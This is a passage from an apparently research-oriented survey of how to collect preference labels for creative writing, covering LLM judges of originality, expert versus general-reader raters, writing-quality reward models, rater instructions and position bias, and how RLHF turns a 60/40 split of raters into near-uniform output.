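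Applying a quality floor first would keep scrambled text away from the judge, and the same models gave varied answers on pairs of ordinary stories. But nobody checked those answers against human ratings of creativity, and asking which story is "better" is not a substitute for asking which is more original. The models also have 7 billion parameters, so a larger judge might easily pass the test. The test is easy enough to run on any judge, with the exact wording the collector plans to use.

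*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* compared ratings from Llama 3.3 70B and 115 human raters on 200 stories, half written by people and half by five recent models. The human raters gave the two halves nearly equal originality scores, 3.13 and 3.18 out of 5, but Llama gave every model-written story a 5 for both originality and overall creativity. Such scores can't produce preference pairs among the model-written stories, and in mixed pairs they can never favour the human-written one.

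On the human-written stories, Llama's creativity scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with people's. The correlation is low partly because the human ratings are noisy, with an average of only 2.21 ratings per story. If one rater's reliability were 0.3, the average rating would have a reliability of about 0.49, and even a perfect judge's scores could not correlate with it above √0.49 = 0.70. Llama's agreement with people on creativity might be moderate once this noise is accounted for, but the noise doesn't explain the perfect scores.

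Models trained to score originality have their own bias. For *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) collected 4,813 unusual uses for a shoe or a fork from 81 students and from GPT-4o. The ideas were scored by two trained human raters, GPT-4o, and two specialised systems, OCSAI and CLAUS, which had been trained on tens of thousands of human ratings. The human raters scored GPT-4o's ideas below those of the more creative half of the students and above those of the less creative half, but all three automated scorers rated them above both.

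The reason seems to be that GPT-4o tended to elaborate its ideas, whereas the students stated theirs briefly. When Domanti and colleagues cut each answer down to its core idea, GPT-4o's average score for its own ideas fell from 3.49 to 2.06, and all three scorers rated the more creative half of the students highest, though OCSAI's margin just missed statistical significance. That comparison favors the students, since each scorer's "more creative" half consisted of the students it had scored highest. The fall in GPT-4o's scores is better evidence that elaboration affects automated ratings. People did not score the shortened answers, so nobody knows how much elaboration had affected human ratings.

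The human ratings in this study also had a weakness, because 94% of all scores were exactly 2 out of 5. At least 88% of randomly chosen pairs would therefore be ties, even though the two raters' ICC was 0.93. A highly reliable scale can still fail to separate most pairs, which is a good reason to ask for direct comparisons or to encourage raters to use the whole scale.

Researchers still use these scorers to compare people with models. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) scores 6,850 unusual uses by people and models with CLAUS, and admissions essays with a model fine-tuned on the judgements of 22 creativity researchers. Averaging the scores within 962 sets of uses reduces random error, but it would not remove a bias towards elaborate answers.

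Before using a model judge, a collector can compare it with one additional human rater. With a single-rater reliability of 0.3, another person's scores should correlate at about √(0.3 × 0.81) = 0.49 with the average of ten raters. A judge with a higher correlation predicts the panel's shared opinion better than another rater would. Running the judge ten times can't replace ten raters, because most of its errors will be the same each time. The collector should also calculate the correlation separately for human-written and model-written responses, and among responses of similar length. OCSAI's correlation with the human raters was 0.59 on the students' ideas but only 0.28 on the full collection, most of which GPT-4o had written.

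## Using professional writers and other experts as raters

Anyone collecting preference data has to decide whose judgement of originality the model should learn. Professional writers are an obvious choice for literary text, since they have read enough to recognise a clichéd image and can fix a bad sentence as well as reject it. But they are scarce and expensive, and those who trained in the same places may share the same taste.

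### Choices, marks, edits and reasons

Besides choosing between two responses, experts can mark the passage that works or fails, rewrite it, or explain their judgement in writing.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, argue for having writers edit a model's responses rather than choose between two of them. Two responses to a prompt may differ in many ways at once, or be equally bad, and a model then learns little from a forced choice between them. An edited response differs from the original only where the writer changed it. The original and the edit also form a preference pair without a further comparison, because the edit is assumed to be better.

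The researchers had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B write paragraphs averaging 205 words, mostly of literary fiction, with instructions to be original and avoid clichés. Eight writers edited 200 of these and described each problem in their own words. The researchers grouped the descriptions into seven categories: clichés, unnecessary exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tense. Eighteen writers then made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs, assigning each edit a category and scoring each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. In one example, a model describes a restaurant where "the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks". In the edited version, a father and daughter have eaten there for two years, since the narrator's mother died.

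The writers scored their own edits, so the scores probably exaggerate the improvement. Edits also provide little information about the originality of ideas, because both versions of a paragraph usually have the same premise, and comparing them doesn't show whether a different premise would have been better. Of the seven categories, only the one for clichés directly concerns originality, and none covers predictable plots.

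Written reasons can cover qualities that nobody listed in advance. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a proposal by Zou and Xu to fine-tune models on experts' written reasoning without first turning it into criteria. They argue that a rubric fixes what counts as good when someone designs it, while creative work can succeed in ways the rubric's designer never expected. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a reward model that learns from human critiques.

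### How edits became a writing-quality reward model

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained reward models on 1,000 paragraphs from an enlarged set of 1,282 edited paragraphs and used the rest for validation and testing. They made four examples from each training paragraph. Two compared the draft with the edited version, one in each order, and two were single paragraphs with the writer's scores. Their best model was ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small network trained on both kinds of example. It predicts a quality score for one paragraph or chooses the better of two.

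They tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons on which each system chose the preferred text. The detector is Pangram, a commercial tool for recognising AI-written text, and o3 is a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

| Dataset | Texts compared | Reward model | o3 | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | A person's and a model's | 99.8 | 67.7 | 100.0 |
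| Art or Artifice | People's and models' | 80.6 | 85.4 | 72.6 |
| Edited paragraphs | Drafts and edited versions | 72.6 | 41.4 | 56.5 |
| Style Mimic | Two people's | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.3 |
| LM Arena | Two models', judged by a crowd | 51.0 | 59.6 | 48.4 |
| Average | | 74.3 | 64.3 | 65.0 |

The average overstates how well the reward model judges quality. A detector that doesn't assess quality gets every Synthetic Mirror pair right, so the reward model may be mostly recognising machine writing there. Without that dataset, its average is 67.9%. It predicts the crowd's judgements no better than chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that those labels are broader and noisier, but o3 predicts them 59.6% of the time, so they aren't pure noise, and the reward model seems to have learned preferences that the crowd doesn't share.

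The researchers then checked whether experts like what the reward model selects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to find weak passages in a draft and rewrite them. For each of 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, a model produced 20 edited versions, and the researchers discarded any that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, a randomly chosen edited version and the highest-scoring one. Three writers ranked each set.

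The highest-scoring version had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the draft 2.26. Most of the improvement came from choosing among the edits, since the random edit ranked only slightly better than the draft. Experts agreed with the reward model's preference 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% when the two scores differed by more than a point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual expert agreed only 55% of the time. A collector could save experts' time by sending them the close pairs and using the reward model for the clear ones.

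For a later analysis, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 180 published paragraphs to the training data, scoring every paragraph by an award-winning author 10 and every paragraph by a student on a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) creative writing programme 7.5. The retrained model scored other award-winning writing above the language models' writing. But the training scores were based on the writers' standing, and no rater judged the paragraphs, so the result is weak evidence of how expert readers would judge such writing.

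### What MFA-trained and general readers preferred

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of expert and lay readers. For the study, 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes imitated 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Each writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the excerpt should contain. Three writers imitated each author, which gave 150 excerpts.

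GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and wrote 50 excerpts each. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage the model would have to imitate. They paired each fine-tuned model's excerpt with the three human excerpts for the same author, making 90 pairs.

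The same 28 MFA-trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers from the United States and Britain judged the pairs. No writer judged their own work, and no judge knew which excerpts came from a model. Judges chose the better-written excerpt in one task and the one closer to the author's style in another, with the author's original passage for comparison. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair.

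The study reports odds ratios, which make the differences look larger than they are. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one, which equals the square of the odds of choosing the AI excerpt. If experts choose the AI excerpt 58% of the time, the ratio is about (0.58/0.42)² = 1.9. The table instead gives the share of individual choices that went to the AI excerpt. The shares for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios, and those for fine-tuned models are as reported in the study.

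| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA-trained | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General | Better written | 57% | 70% |

General readers thought the excerpts from prompted models were better written, but experts thought they were worse. The choice of raters would therefore have determined whether the preference data trained a model towards or away from those excerpts. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI excerpts, and experts' preferences changed more.

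Experts seem to have disliked recurring features of the prompted models' writing. Pangram, an AI detector, classified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, experts were less likely to choose those with higher detection scores, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers did not penalise text that the detector flagged.

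The models were fine-tuned on books, not expert labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether expert preference data improves a model. It does show that experts can prefer text that imitates an existing author and follows a supplied plot. A high expert score for writing quality is therefore poor evidence of originality.

### Reddit votes and screenwriters' choices

Crowd votes are far more plentiful than expert judgements. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. Raw vote counts favour earlier stories, which have longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the winning story appeared later than the losing one. They also required at least ten votes for each story and a vote difference of at least 25%, and removed pairs until longer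 stories won no more often than shorter ones. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

The best reward models trained on these pairs agreed with the votes 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model without special training. The filters mattered more than the number of pairs. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times stalled at 65% accuracy. When trained on 1.03 million pairs with that rule but no correction for length, it reached 70% but strongly favoured longer stories.

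Fein and colleagues also tested the reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowd workers compared the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest. They chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41%, a small gap between the top and bottom of 64 stories. A reward model's accuracy in predicting votes on human-written stories may therefore be a poor guide to how useful it will be for training.

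Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, instead had professional screenwriters label over 4,000 pairs of story continuations for training and another 500 for testing. The resulting reward model writes an analysis of both stories before choosing one. It agreed with the screenwriters on 68.3% of the test pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. In a separate evaluation, people preferred stories from a model trained with the new reward to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons and preferred Gemini's in 25.4%.

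The expert labels had less influence on the written analyses than this suggests. The training labels recorded only which story won, so Gemini wrote the reasons. The researchers kept its reasons only for the roughly 1,400 pairs on which it agreed with the screenwriters regardless of which story it read first. Pairs on which the screenwriters noticed something that Gemini missed therefore contributed no written reasons, but a later stage of training still used their labels, along with labels on which several language models agreed.

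Reasoning improved accuracy for Li and colleagues but reduced it from 78% to 72% for Fein and colleagues, whose reward model only imitated reasoning written by GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts, which may explain the difference. The two projects' accuracy figures aren't comparable, because the Reddit pairs exclude close votes and the screenwriters judged different material.

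### Do experts agree more with one another?

There is good evidence that experts agree with each other more than general readers do when rating literary prose. In the study of imitated authors, MFA-trained readers had a kappa for writing quality of 0.41 with prompted models and 0.67 with fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for general readers. The experts agreed more on the fine-tuned models' excerpts, which the detector usually missed, so their agreement was not simply a shared dislike of machine clichés. The ten poets in the earlier comparison of poem ratings also had a higher single-rater reliability than the students.

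Experts in other creative fields often disagree. *DesignPref* (2025) reports that trained designers choosing between app screens agreed 62.4% of the time, with an alpha of 0.248. Agreement reached 72% for forms but was close to chance for login screens and media players. A single designer's choice is therefore a noisy label, though designers may still agree more than laypeople would, since the study had no lay panel for comparison.

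For *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) had 28 creative professionals from 13 countries judge AI-made advertisements, brand images, product videos, web pages and desktop apps. The professionals agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about its visual appeal. For advertisements, agreement on rankings (Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.35 when the task was to explore ideas to 0.55 when it was to polish a nearly finished design. With five raters in each field, random rankings would average 0.2. For web pages, agreement instead fell from 0.48 to 0.33 once all the pages worked and raters chose by personal taste.

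These results suggest using different panels for different questions. Two or three experts may be enough to check that outputs meet a minimum standard of quality, because most professionals recognise the same faults. Judging taste or originality requires more raters, even if each one is highly skilled.

### Do experts value originality more?

Experts' written reasons suggest that they notice more than general readers do, at least about style. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared reasons from the same 28 writers with those from 131 general readers. General readers often praised text that "flows well" or was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, quoted particular lines and discussed voice, imagery and point of view. For one pair of excerpts, an expert praised the second's "idiosyncratic narrative voice", while a general reader chose the first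 because the second was hard to grasp. Saakyan and colleagues' results on novel expressions also suggest this difference, though their experts and general readers read different material.

Experts can also choose familiar text. In an interview after the study, one of the 28 writers worried about having chosen the easier excerpt over the more unusual one. Professional readers don't always recognise distinguished work. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* recounts a 1975 experiment in which someone retyped Jerzy Kosinski's *Steps*, a winner of the National Book Award, and submitted it under another name to the publisher Houghton Mifflin, which rejected it.

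Crowds don't always prefer predictable writing, either. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories from LitBench and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever joke, while many of the losers were dry or confusing. Reddit readers apparently reward surprise, but perhaps only one familiar kind, so a model trained on their votes might learn to end every story with a punchline.

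None of this directly tests whether experts value originality more than general readers do. The writers who imitated famous authors were given plots, which left them little room for new ideas, and the questions were about quality and style. A better test would show experts and general readers the same pairs of responses, matched for quality but with one premise more original than the other, and compare how often each group chooses the more original response.

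### Does training on expert labels make output more varied?

None of these groups reported measuring how much responses to the same prompt differed. Chakrabarty and colleagues had writers rank the responses that their reward model selected. Li and colleagues measured how often people preferred their model's stories and collected ratings of coherence, creativity and engagement for individual stories. Fein and colleagues measured agreement with votes and crowd workers.

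Expert labels might even narrow the model's output towards what the panel likes, because raters who agree more produce larger differences in reward. With a KL coefficient of 0.5, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a response over its rival by 2.25 if 60% of raters prefer it, and by 16 if 80% do.

Training on expert preferences could at first make the output more varied. If experts consistently prefer kinds of response that the reference model rarely writes, moderate training would make those kinds more common. Stronger training could then make them the new default and reduce variety again.

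A collector could test whether labels from experts or general readers lead to more range by having both groups label the same candidate sets. The collector would train one model on each group's labels, keeping both models equally close to the reference model, then sample 50 responses from each model to each test prompt and count the distinct premises or forms.

### Replacing one narrow taste with another

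Training on the preferences of a small expert panel may reduce a model's clichés but teach it the habits of one school of writing. In the study of imitated authors, 27 of the 28 writers were on MFA programmes or had completed them, and the other was a PhD student or graduate in English. They were ethnically diverse, but all lived in the United States and were between 25 and 35. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who argued that creative-writing programmes greatly influenced the fiction Americans write. The writers who produced the edited paragraphs also had MFA backgrounds, and one of the programmes' best-known rules, "show, don't tell", underlies the category of unnecessary exposition. A reward model trained on their edits might penalise a narrator who deliberately explains too much, or an ornate style that another tradition admires.

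Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since their reward reflects the preferences of their particular annotators. Using a crowd doesn't avoid the problem. Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated, so even many votes can represent a narrow group.

Rotating the panel can reduce the effect of individual raters' tastes on the reward model. Suppose raters differ in how much they like ornate prose, with a standard deviation of one point. If the same three people label everything, their average will typically differ from that of the pool they came from by 1/√3, or 0.58 points, and the reward model will learn that difference. If 30 people share the work, still with three per response, the typical difference is 1/√30, or 0.18 points. The number of ratings is the same, but recruiting and training more people takes extra work.

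Rotating raters averages out only the differences within the pool. Thirty graduates of similar programmes would still pass on whatever those programmes taught them, so a collector also needs to mix backgrounds. A panel for fiction might include genre novelists, poets, translators, editors from several countries and keen readers without literary training. Hopkins and colleagues' panel shows that recruiting professionals from many countries is feasible. The studies described here don't test whether rotating or mixing panels changes what a trained model writes.

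Mixing raters with different tastes can keep training from narrowing a model's range further, but it doesn't restore range the reference model has already lost. If half the panel prefers ornate prose and half prefers plain prose, their labels cancel out and neither style earns more reward, so training leaves the two styles in roughly the proportions the reference model already had. To make a neglected style more common, a collector would have to record which raters preferred it, or reward range directly.

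Collectors should be careful about removing raters who disagree with the rest. *TASTE* (2026) describes two panels of five graphic designers, each with one member who agreed least with the others on nearly every question. It suggests giving such a designer's labels less weight or collecting a second round of labels, rather than excluding the designer. But giving the labels less weight still reduces the influence of an unusual taste. A second round could instead have the designer repeat some comparisons without seeing the earlier answers. If the answers match, they probably reflect a real difference in taste that the dataset should keep.

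Experts' time is also too valuable to spend on obvious failures. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025) describes an automatic filter that removed clearly bad screens before designers saw them, so the designers could comment on subtler differences. A similar filter could work for writing, if someone checks a sample of the rejected responses for good work in an unfamiliar style.

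## Rater instructions, time limits and screen layout

Raters' choices also depend on the question's wording, the time allowed for an answer and what else is on the screen. Collectors can easily change all of these, but nobody appears to have measured how any of them affects α, the weight on typical text that Zhang and colleagues estimated. The relevant evidence comes partly from preference labels for language models and partly from psychology, where the tasks are different, and several points are only conjecture.

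### Wording the question

Guidelines often let raters choose their own criteria. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told one group to judge responses on "whatever criteria you think are important". Another group first checked each response for errors such as repetition, factual mistakes and going off topic. Neither group's instructions mentioned originality. Both kinds of instructions may strengthen raters' preference for typical text, though this is conjecture. A rater with no criterion in mind can go by how easily the text reads, and a rater checking for errors may see an unexpected premise as off topic.

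Hosking and colleagues found that the errors raters marked correlated more strongly with those raters' own quality scores than with the scores of raters who weren't asked to check for errors. They conclude that checking for errors made raters weigh them more heavily. But the raters who marked the errors also gave the scores in the stronger correlation, so a halo effect could also explain it.

Cleaner evidence comes from a task without any text. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people how a vehicle scores points on a grid, then had them compare pairs of routes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the task. Changing only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one that encouraged a particular way of comparing routes, had a significant effect in some cases but not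 others. Training people to compare routes in a particular way worked more reliably. A single sentence asking raters to value originality may therefore have little effect.

Psychologists usually define the criterion in more detail. Judges in *An Experimental Approach to Investigate the Involvement of Cognitive Load* scored ideas for uncommonness, remoteness, cleverness and appropriateness, and one judge's scores had a reliability of 0.66. Researchers told the untrained raters in *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* that there were no "correct" answers and that similar ideas should get similar ratings. Someone collecting preference data could ask raters, "Both stories make sense. Which has the less expected idea?"

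Other qualities of an output can still influence how raters answer a specific question. Hosking and colleagues had language models write in different tones, asked crowd workers to mark factual errors, and carefully checked a sample themselves. Their results exclude refusals.

| Tone requested | Responses with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
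| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The sample was small, so the percentages are rough, but crowd workers clearly missed more errors in confident text. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. A confident tone might also make a stale idea look fresher, though nobody seems to have tested this. Collectors can reduce the risk by matching the tone of the responses in each pair.

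### Examples in the guidelines

In psychology, showing raters examples makes their ratings more consistent. *What Makes Children's Responses to Creativity Assessments Difficult to Judge Reliably?* (Dumas, Acar and colleagues, 2023) describes research in which online workers agreed more after seeing example responses for each score. In another project, graduate students trained with a professional actor's help came to agree closely with the actor's ratings, so examples teach raters the taste of whoever chose them.

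Showing raters examples of unusual responses with high scores could weaken their preference for typical text. They might also start to reward whatever resembles the examples, so that a surreal joke in the guidelines produces a dataset that favours surreal jokes. This risk is conjecture, but giving different raters different examples would reduce it. The examples should also include an unusual response that deserves a low score.

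Examples in rater instructions should come from the same kind of task as the responses raters will label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on one grid game and tested them on another. Only the simpler of the two rules they taught carried over, and people taught the harder rule reported more trouble focusing.

More guidance does not necessarily help AI annotators. *AIR* (2025) compares models trained by DPO on labels that AI annotators produced under different instructions. With basic instructions for comparing pairs, the trained models averaged 41.7 on a group of benchmarks. Adding guidelines lowered the average to 41.2, and having the annotators simply score one response at a time raised it to 42.7. The benchmarks measure general ability, so the results could differ for labels of originality.

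### Letting raters mark a tie

A rater who has to pick between two equally useful responses may choose the more typical one. Suppose 59% of raters do so when forced to choose. If 60% of raters would mark a tie when allowed, and the rest still split 59 to 41, counting each tie as half a win for each response lowers the typical response's share to 53.6%. Discarding the ties would leave it at 59%, so a tie button helps only if the developer uses the ties in training.

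Whether this effect applies to typicality is conjecture, but surveys show that people often answer without having an opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. They also found examples in PRISM, a preference dataset about values, including an annotator who saw the same exchange of greetings three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

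Tie buttons let hurried raters skip difficult comparisons, including some they might have decided on originality. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't tell" would show whether a rater judged the outputs equally good or couldn't decide.

### Time and workload

Psychologists have studied workload more than time limits. Dumas and colleagues report that Forthmann and colleagues (2017) found more disagreement when judges gave one originality score to several ideas at once, especially if the set was large and varied. Workload here means the number of ideas in one judgement, so the result supports keeping sets small. It doesn't show how deadlines affect judges, or whether a heavier workload makes them prefer typical text.

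In another study that Dumas and colleagues cite, 166 students rated creative ideas, and those who took longer distinguished better between more and less creative ones. The students set their own pace, so careful raters may simply have worked more slowly. A short time limit would plausibly increase α, because a reader notices at once whether prose is smooth but may need a moment to recognise a borrowed plot.

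Paying raters per item can act as a time limit. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for each pair that raters scored for overall quality, and median earnings were over £13 an hour. That implies raters typically spent less than a minute and a half reading a prompt and two responses and scoring both.

Hurrying could also do harm by adding random errors to the labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped some of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset, before training reward models on them. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. With more labels flipped, the reward models relied more on length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. Noisy labels might similarly make a reward model rely more on typicality, even if the raters' own α stayed the same.

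Long sessions seem less of a problem. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares preference ratings of text and audio, reports that longer sessions were more efficient without reducing data quality. Raters' tastes could still change during a session, because repeated exposure might make them more comfortable with a familiar style or tired of a cliché, such as the lighthouse keeper. If raters do tire of clichés, grouping similar prompts together would lower α. Collectors could check for these changes by recording each comparison's place in the session.

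### Order and neighbouring responses

*Same Words, Different Judgments* also reports a strong recency bias in both text and audio, with raters favouring the response they met last. Wu describes a classic psychology experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Lambert warns of prefix bias, in which the beginning of a response influences the choice too much. A strange opening might then hurt a story's chances more than a strange ending. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing chatbots, adds that people may think better of responses that appear faster.

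Position bias favours typical text only if typical text tends to appear in the favoured position. This could easily happen when a model is asked for four different stories at once, because it may write its most typical one first. Randomising the order prevents this. If the software also records where each response appeared, the collector can estimate the average effect of position by adding a position term to the Bradley–Terry formula.

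Showing other responses on the screen can help raters recognise what is ordinary. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, warns that people who see a text alone may rate it too highly because they do not think of better alternatives. Dumas and colleagues describe research in which raters relied on their own idea of a normal answer when judging children's answers. A collector could give all raters the same standard by showing three of the model's usual answers beside the pair being compared. A rater who has just read three puns about mugging may be less impressed by a fourth. Nobody appears to have tried this with preference labels.

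Showing raters a varied set can also draw them towards the options in the middle. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026), 50 people chose their favourites from sets of eight designs, two of which were central. They picked a central design 56% of the time when the set was varied and 34% when the designs were similar, compared with 25% expected by chance. They gave much the same reasons whether or not they chose a central design.

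Some of the difference may arise because people can hardly tell the centre from the edge when all the designs look alike. Still, if the effect carries over to text, varied candidate sets could increase the preference for middling responses. Showing raters two responses at a time would avoid this, because a pair has no middle option.

### Asking for written reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work for the view that giving reasons makes annotators more careful, but does not test it. Having to explain a choice might lead a rater to notice a cliché. It might also favour typical text, because it is easier to write "clear and well organised" than to explain why an odd image works. Neither effect on α has been measured.

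Raters' reasons are also imperfect evidence of why they chose a response, because even a fluent explanation may have been formed after the choice. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot responses and, on 20% of trials, secretly showed them the rejected response on the page where they explained their choice. They did not report the swap in 91% of those trials. One person had chosen an account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it contained errors. Some explanations matched the original choice, so people had not always forgotten it.

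Reasons can still be useful for training. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model to match annotators' reasons as well as their verdicts, and report a 7% improvement on creative writing when they used it to train a language model. Their method keeps concrete reasons and filters out general subjective ones, which could include comments such as "I didn't see that coming". For a separate test of creative writing, they also dropped examples on which annotators disagreed, leaving 207 of 350. A collector interested in originality should keep the subjective reasons and the disputed examples, and ask raters to mark the passage that surprised them.

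### A randomised test of α

A direct experiment would randomly assign raters to four groups. Two groups would get ordinary instructions, one with no time limit and one with a limit of half the median time raters took in an untimed pilot. The other two would have the same time conditions but be told to give weight to originality. Every group would judge the same pairs of texts, so differences between groups could not come from the texts.

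A separate panel would first score each response's usefulness, u, and a base model would supply its average log-likelihood per token, ℓ, with the prompt included. Some pairs should be equal in usefulness and others clearly unequal, and all should be similar in length. The collector would then fit this model separately for each group:

P(A chosen) = σ(λ × [u(A) − u(B)] + κ × [ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)] + δ × position)

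Position is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The estimate of α is κ/λ, the weight on typicality relative to the weight on usefulness. α is a ratio because careless answers reduce both weights. If ordinary raters had λ = 1 and κ = 0.57, while hurried raters had λ = 0.5 and κ = 0.4, the hurried group's typicality weight would be smaller but its α would be higher, at 0.8 compared with 0.57.

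Suppose the ordinary group picks the more typical of two equally useful responses 59% of the time, and new instructions halve the excess over 50%, lowering the rate to 54.5%. Detecting the change with 80% probability would take about 1,900 independent judgements per group. Judgements by the same person or about the same pair are not independent, so 4,000 per group would be safer, for example 400 pairs with ten raters each. If each person judges 40 pairs, each group needs 100 raters.

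The pairs should also include some in which the less typical response is strained or makes no sense. If raters choose those responses more often when given the originality instructions, the instructions are leading them to reward oddness.

### Compliance or preference

Raters told to prize originality may choose the response they think the researcher wants, in which case their labels would measure compliance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiment shows that this is possible, since training and displayed information changed participants' choices even though they had all learned the same scoring rules. The paper also cites evidence that people override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train a system.

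Ordinary preference labels depend on instructions too. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement from raters whose answers serve as evidence. It places OpenAI's InstructGPT project in the first group, because its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and that they had written the labelling instructions themselves. If a developer wants raters to apply a stated standard of originality, the raters need to follow the instructions. Their compliance becomes a problem if the developer presents the labels as evidence of what readers like.

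Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking whether a rater gives the same answer when an item is reworded or shown in a different order. These checks can expose arbitrary answers, but a rater who faithfully follows an instruction would pass them. It is more useful here to check another of their criteria, whether stated preferences predict what people choose. After the experiment, raters could pick which of two models should write a story for them to keep, with no mention of originality. If raters told to prize originality chose the model that writes more typical stories as often as everyone else did, the instruction probably changed their labels but not their tastes.

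The simplest protection is to ask two questions and store the answers separately. For "Which is more original?", raters apply a definition. For "Which would you rather read?", they state a preference, and the instructions should not encourage them to value novelty. Different people should answer the two questions, as with originality and quality scores. The developer can then publish the exact wording of both questions and the weight given to originality. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who treat RLHF as a kind of survey, found that current disclosures about it give too little detail for outsiders to judge whose views a deployed system reflects.

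## Keeping raters' disagreement in the labels

Even careful raters who understand the question disagree about which of two jokes is funnier. Data collectors usually settle this by majority vote, which assumes that each item has one right label and that anyone who chose another made a mistake. That assumption is reasonable for questions of fact but not for judgments of humor.

Perspectivist annotation treats disagreement as information about how people differ. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) gives two arguments for it: that raters often disagree in ways worth recording, and that a combined label can misrepresent a population even when the raters are a diverse sample of it. A collector who takes this approach keeps each person's answer, or at least a distributional label such as "15 chose A and 10 chose B".

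Keeping individual answers isn't enough to make a method perspectivist. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces many methods to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, which uses every rater's answers to estimate one hidden true label per item and an error rate for each rater. The model assigns a high error rate to a rater who often dissents, which leaves that rater with little influence. A perspectivist model would instead try to predict that rater's next answer.

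### What training does to a 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of raters prefer joke A to joke B, and the reference model writes each equally often. The Bradley–Terry formula reproduces the raters' choices when the gap in reward is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

The best possible trained model multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.405/β), or 1.5^(1/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is about 58, so A makes up about 98% of the outputs. The 40% of raters who prefer joke B almost never get it, even though the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly.

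Majority voting makes the problem worse. If five raters judge each pair and 60% of people prefer A, the majority favours A in 68% of panels. A reward model trained on the majority labels learns a reward gap of 0.77, instead of the 0.405 it would learn from the individual votes.

| β | A's share, trained on individual votes | A's share, trained on majority votes of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 68% |
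| 0.5 | 69% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.95% |

Keeping the votes helps a little, but at a small β the model still writes A almost every time. Preference matching regularisation changes the training objective and is meant to make the model reproduce the raters' proportions.

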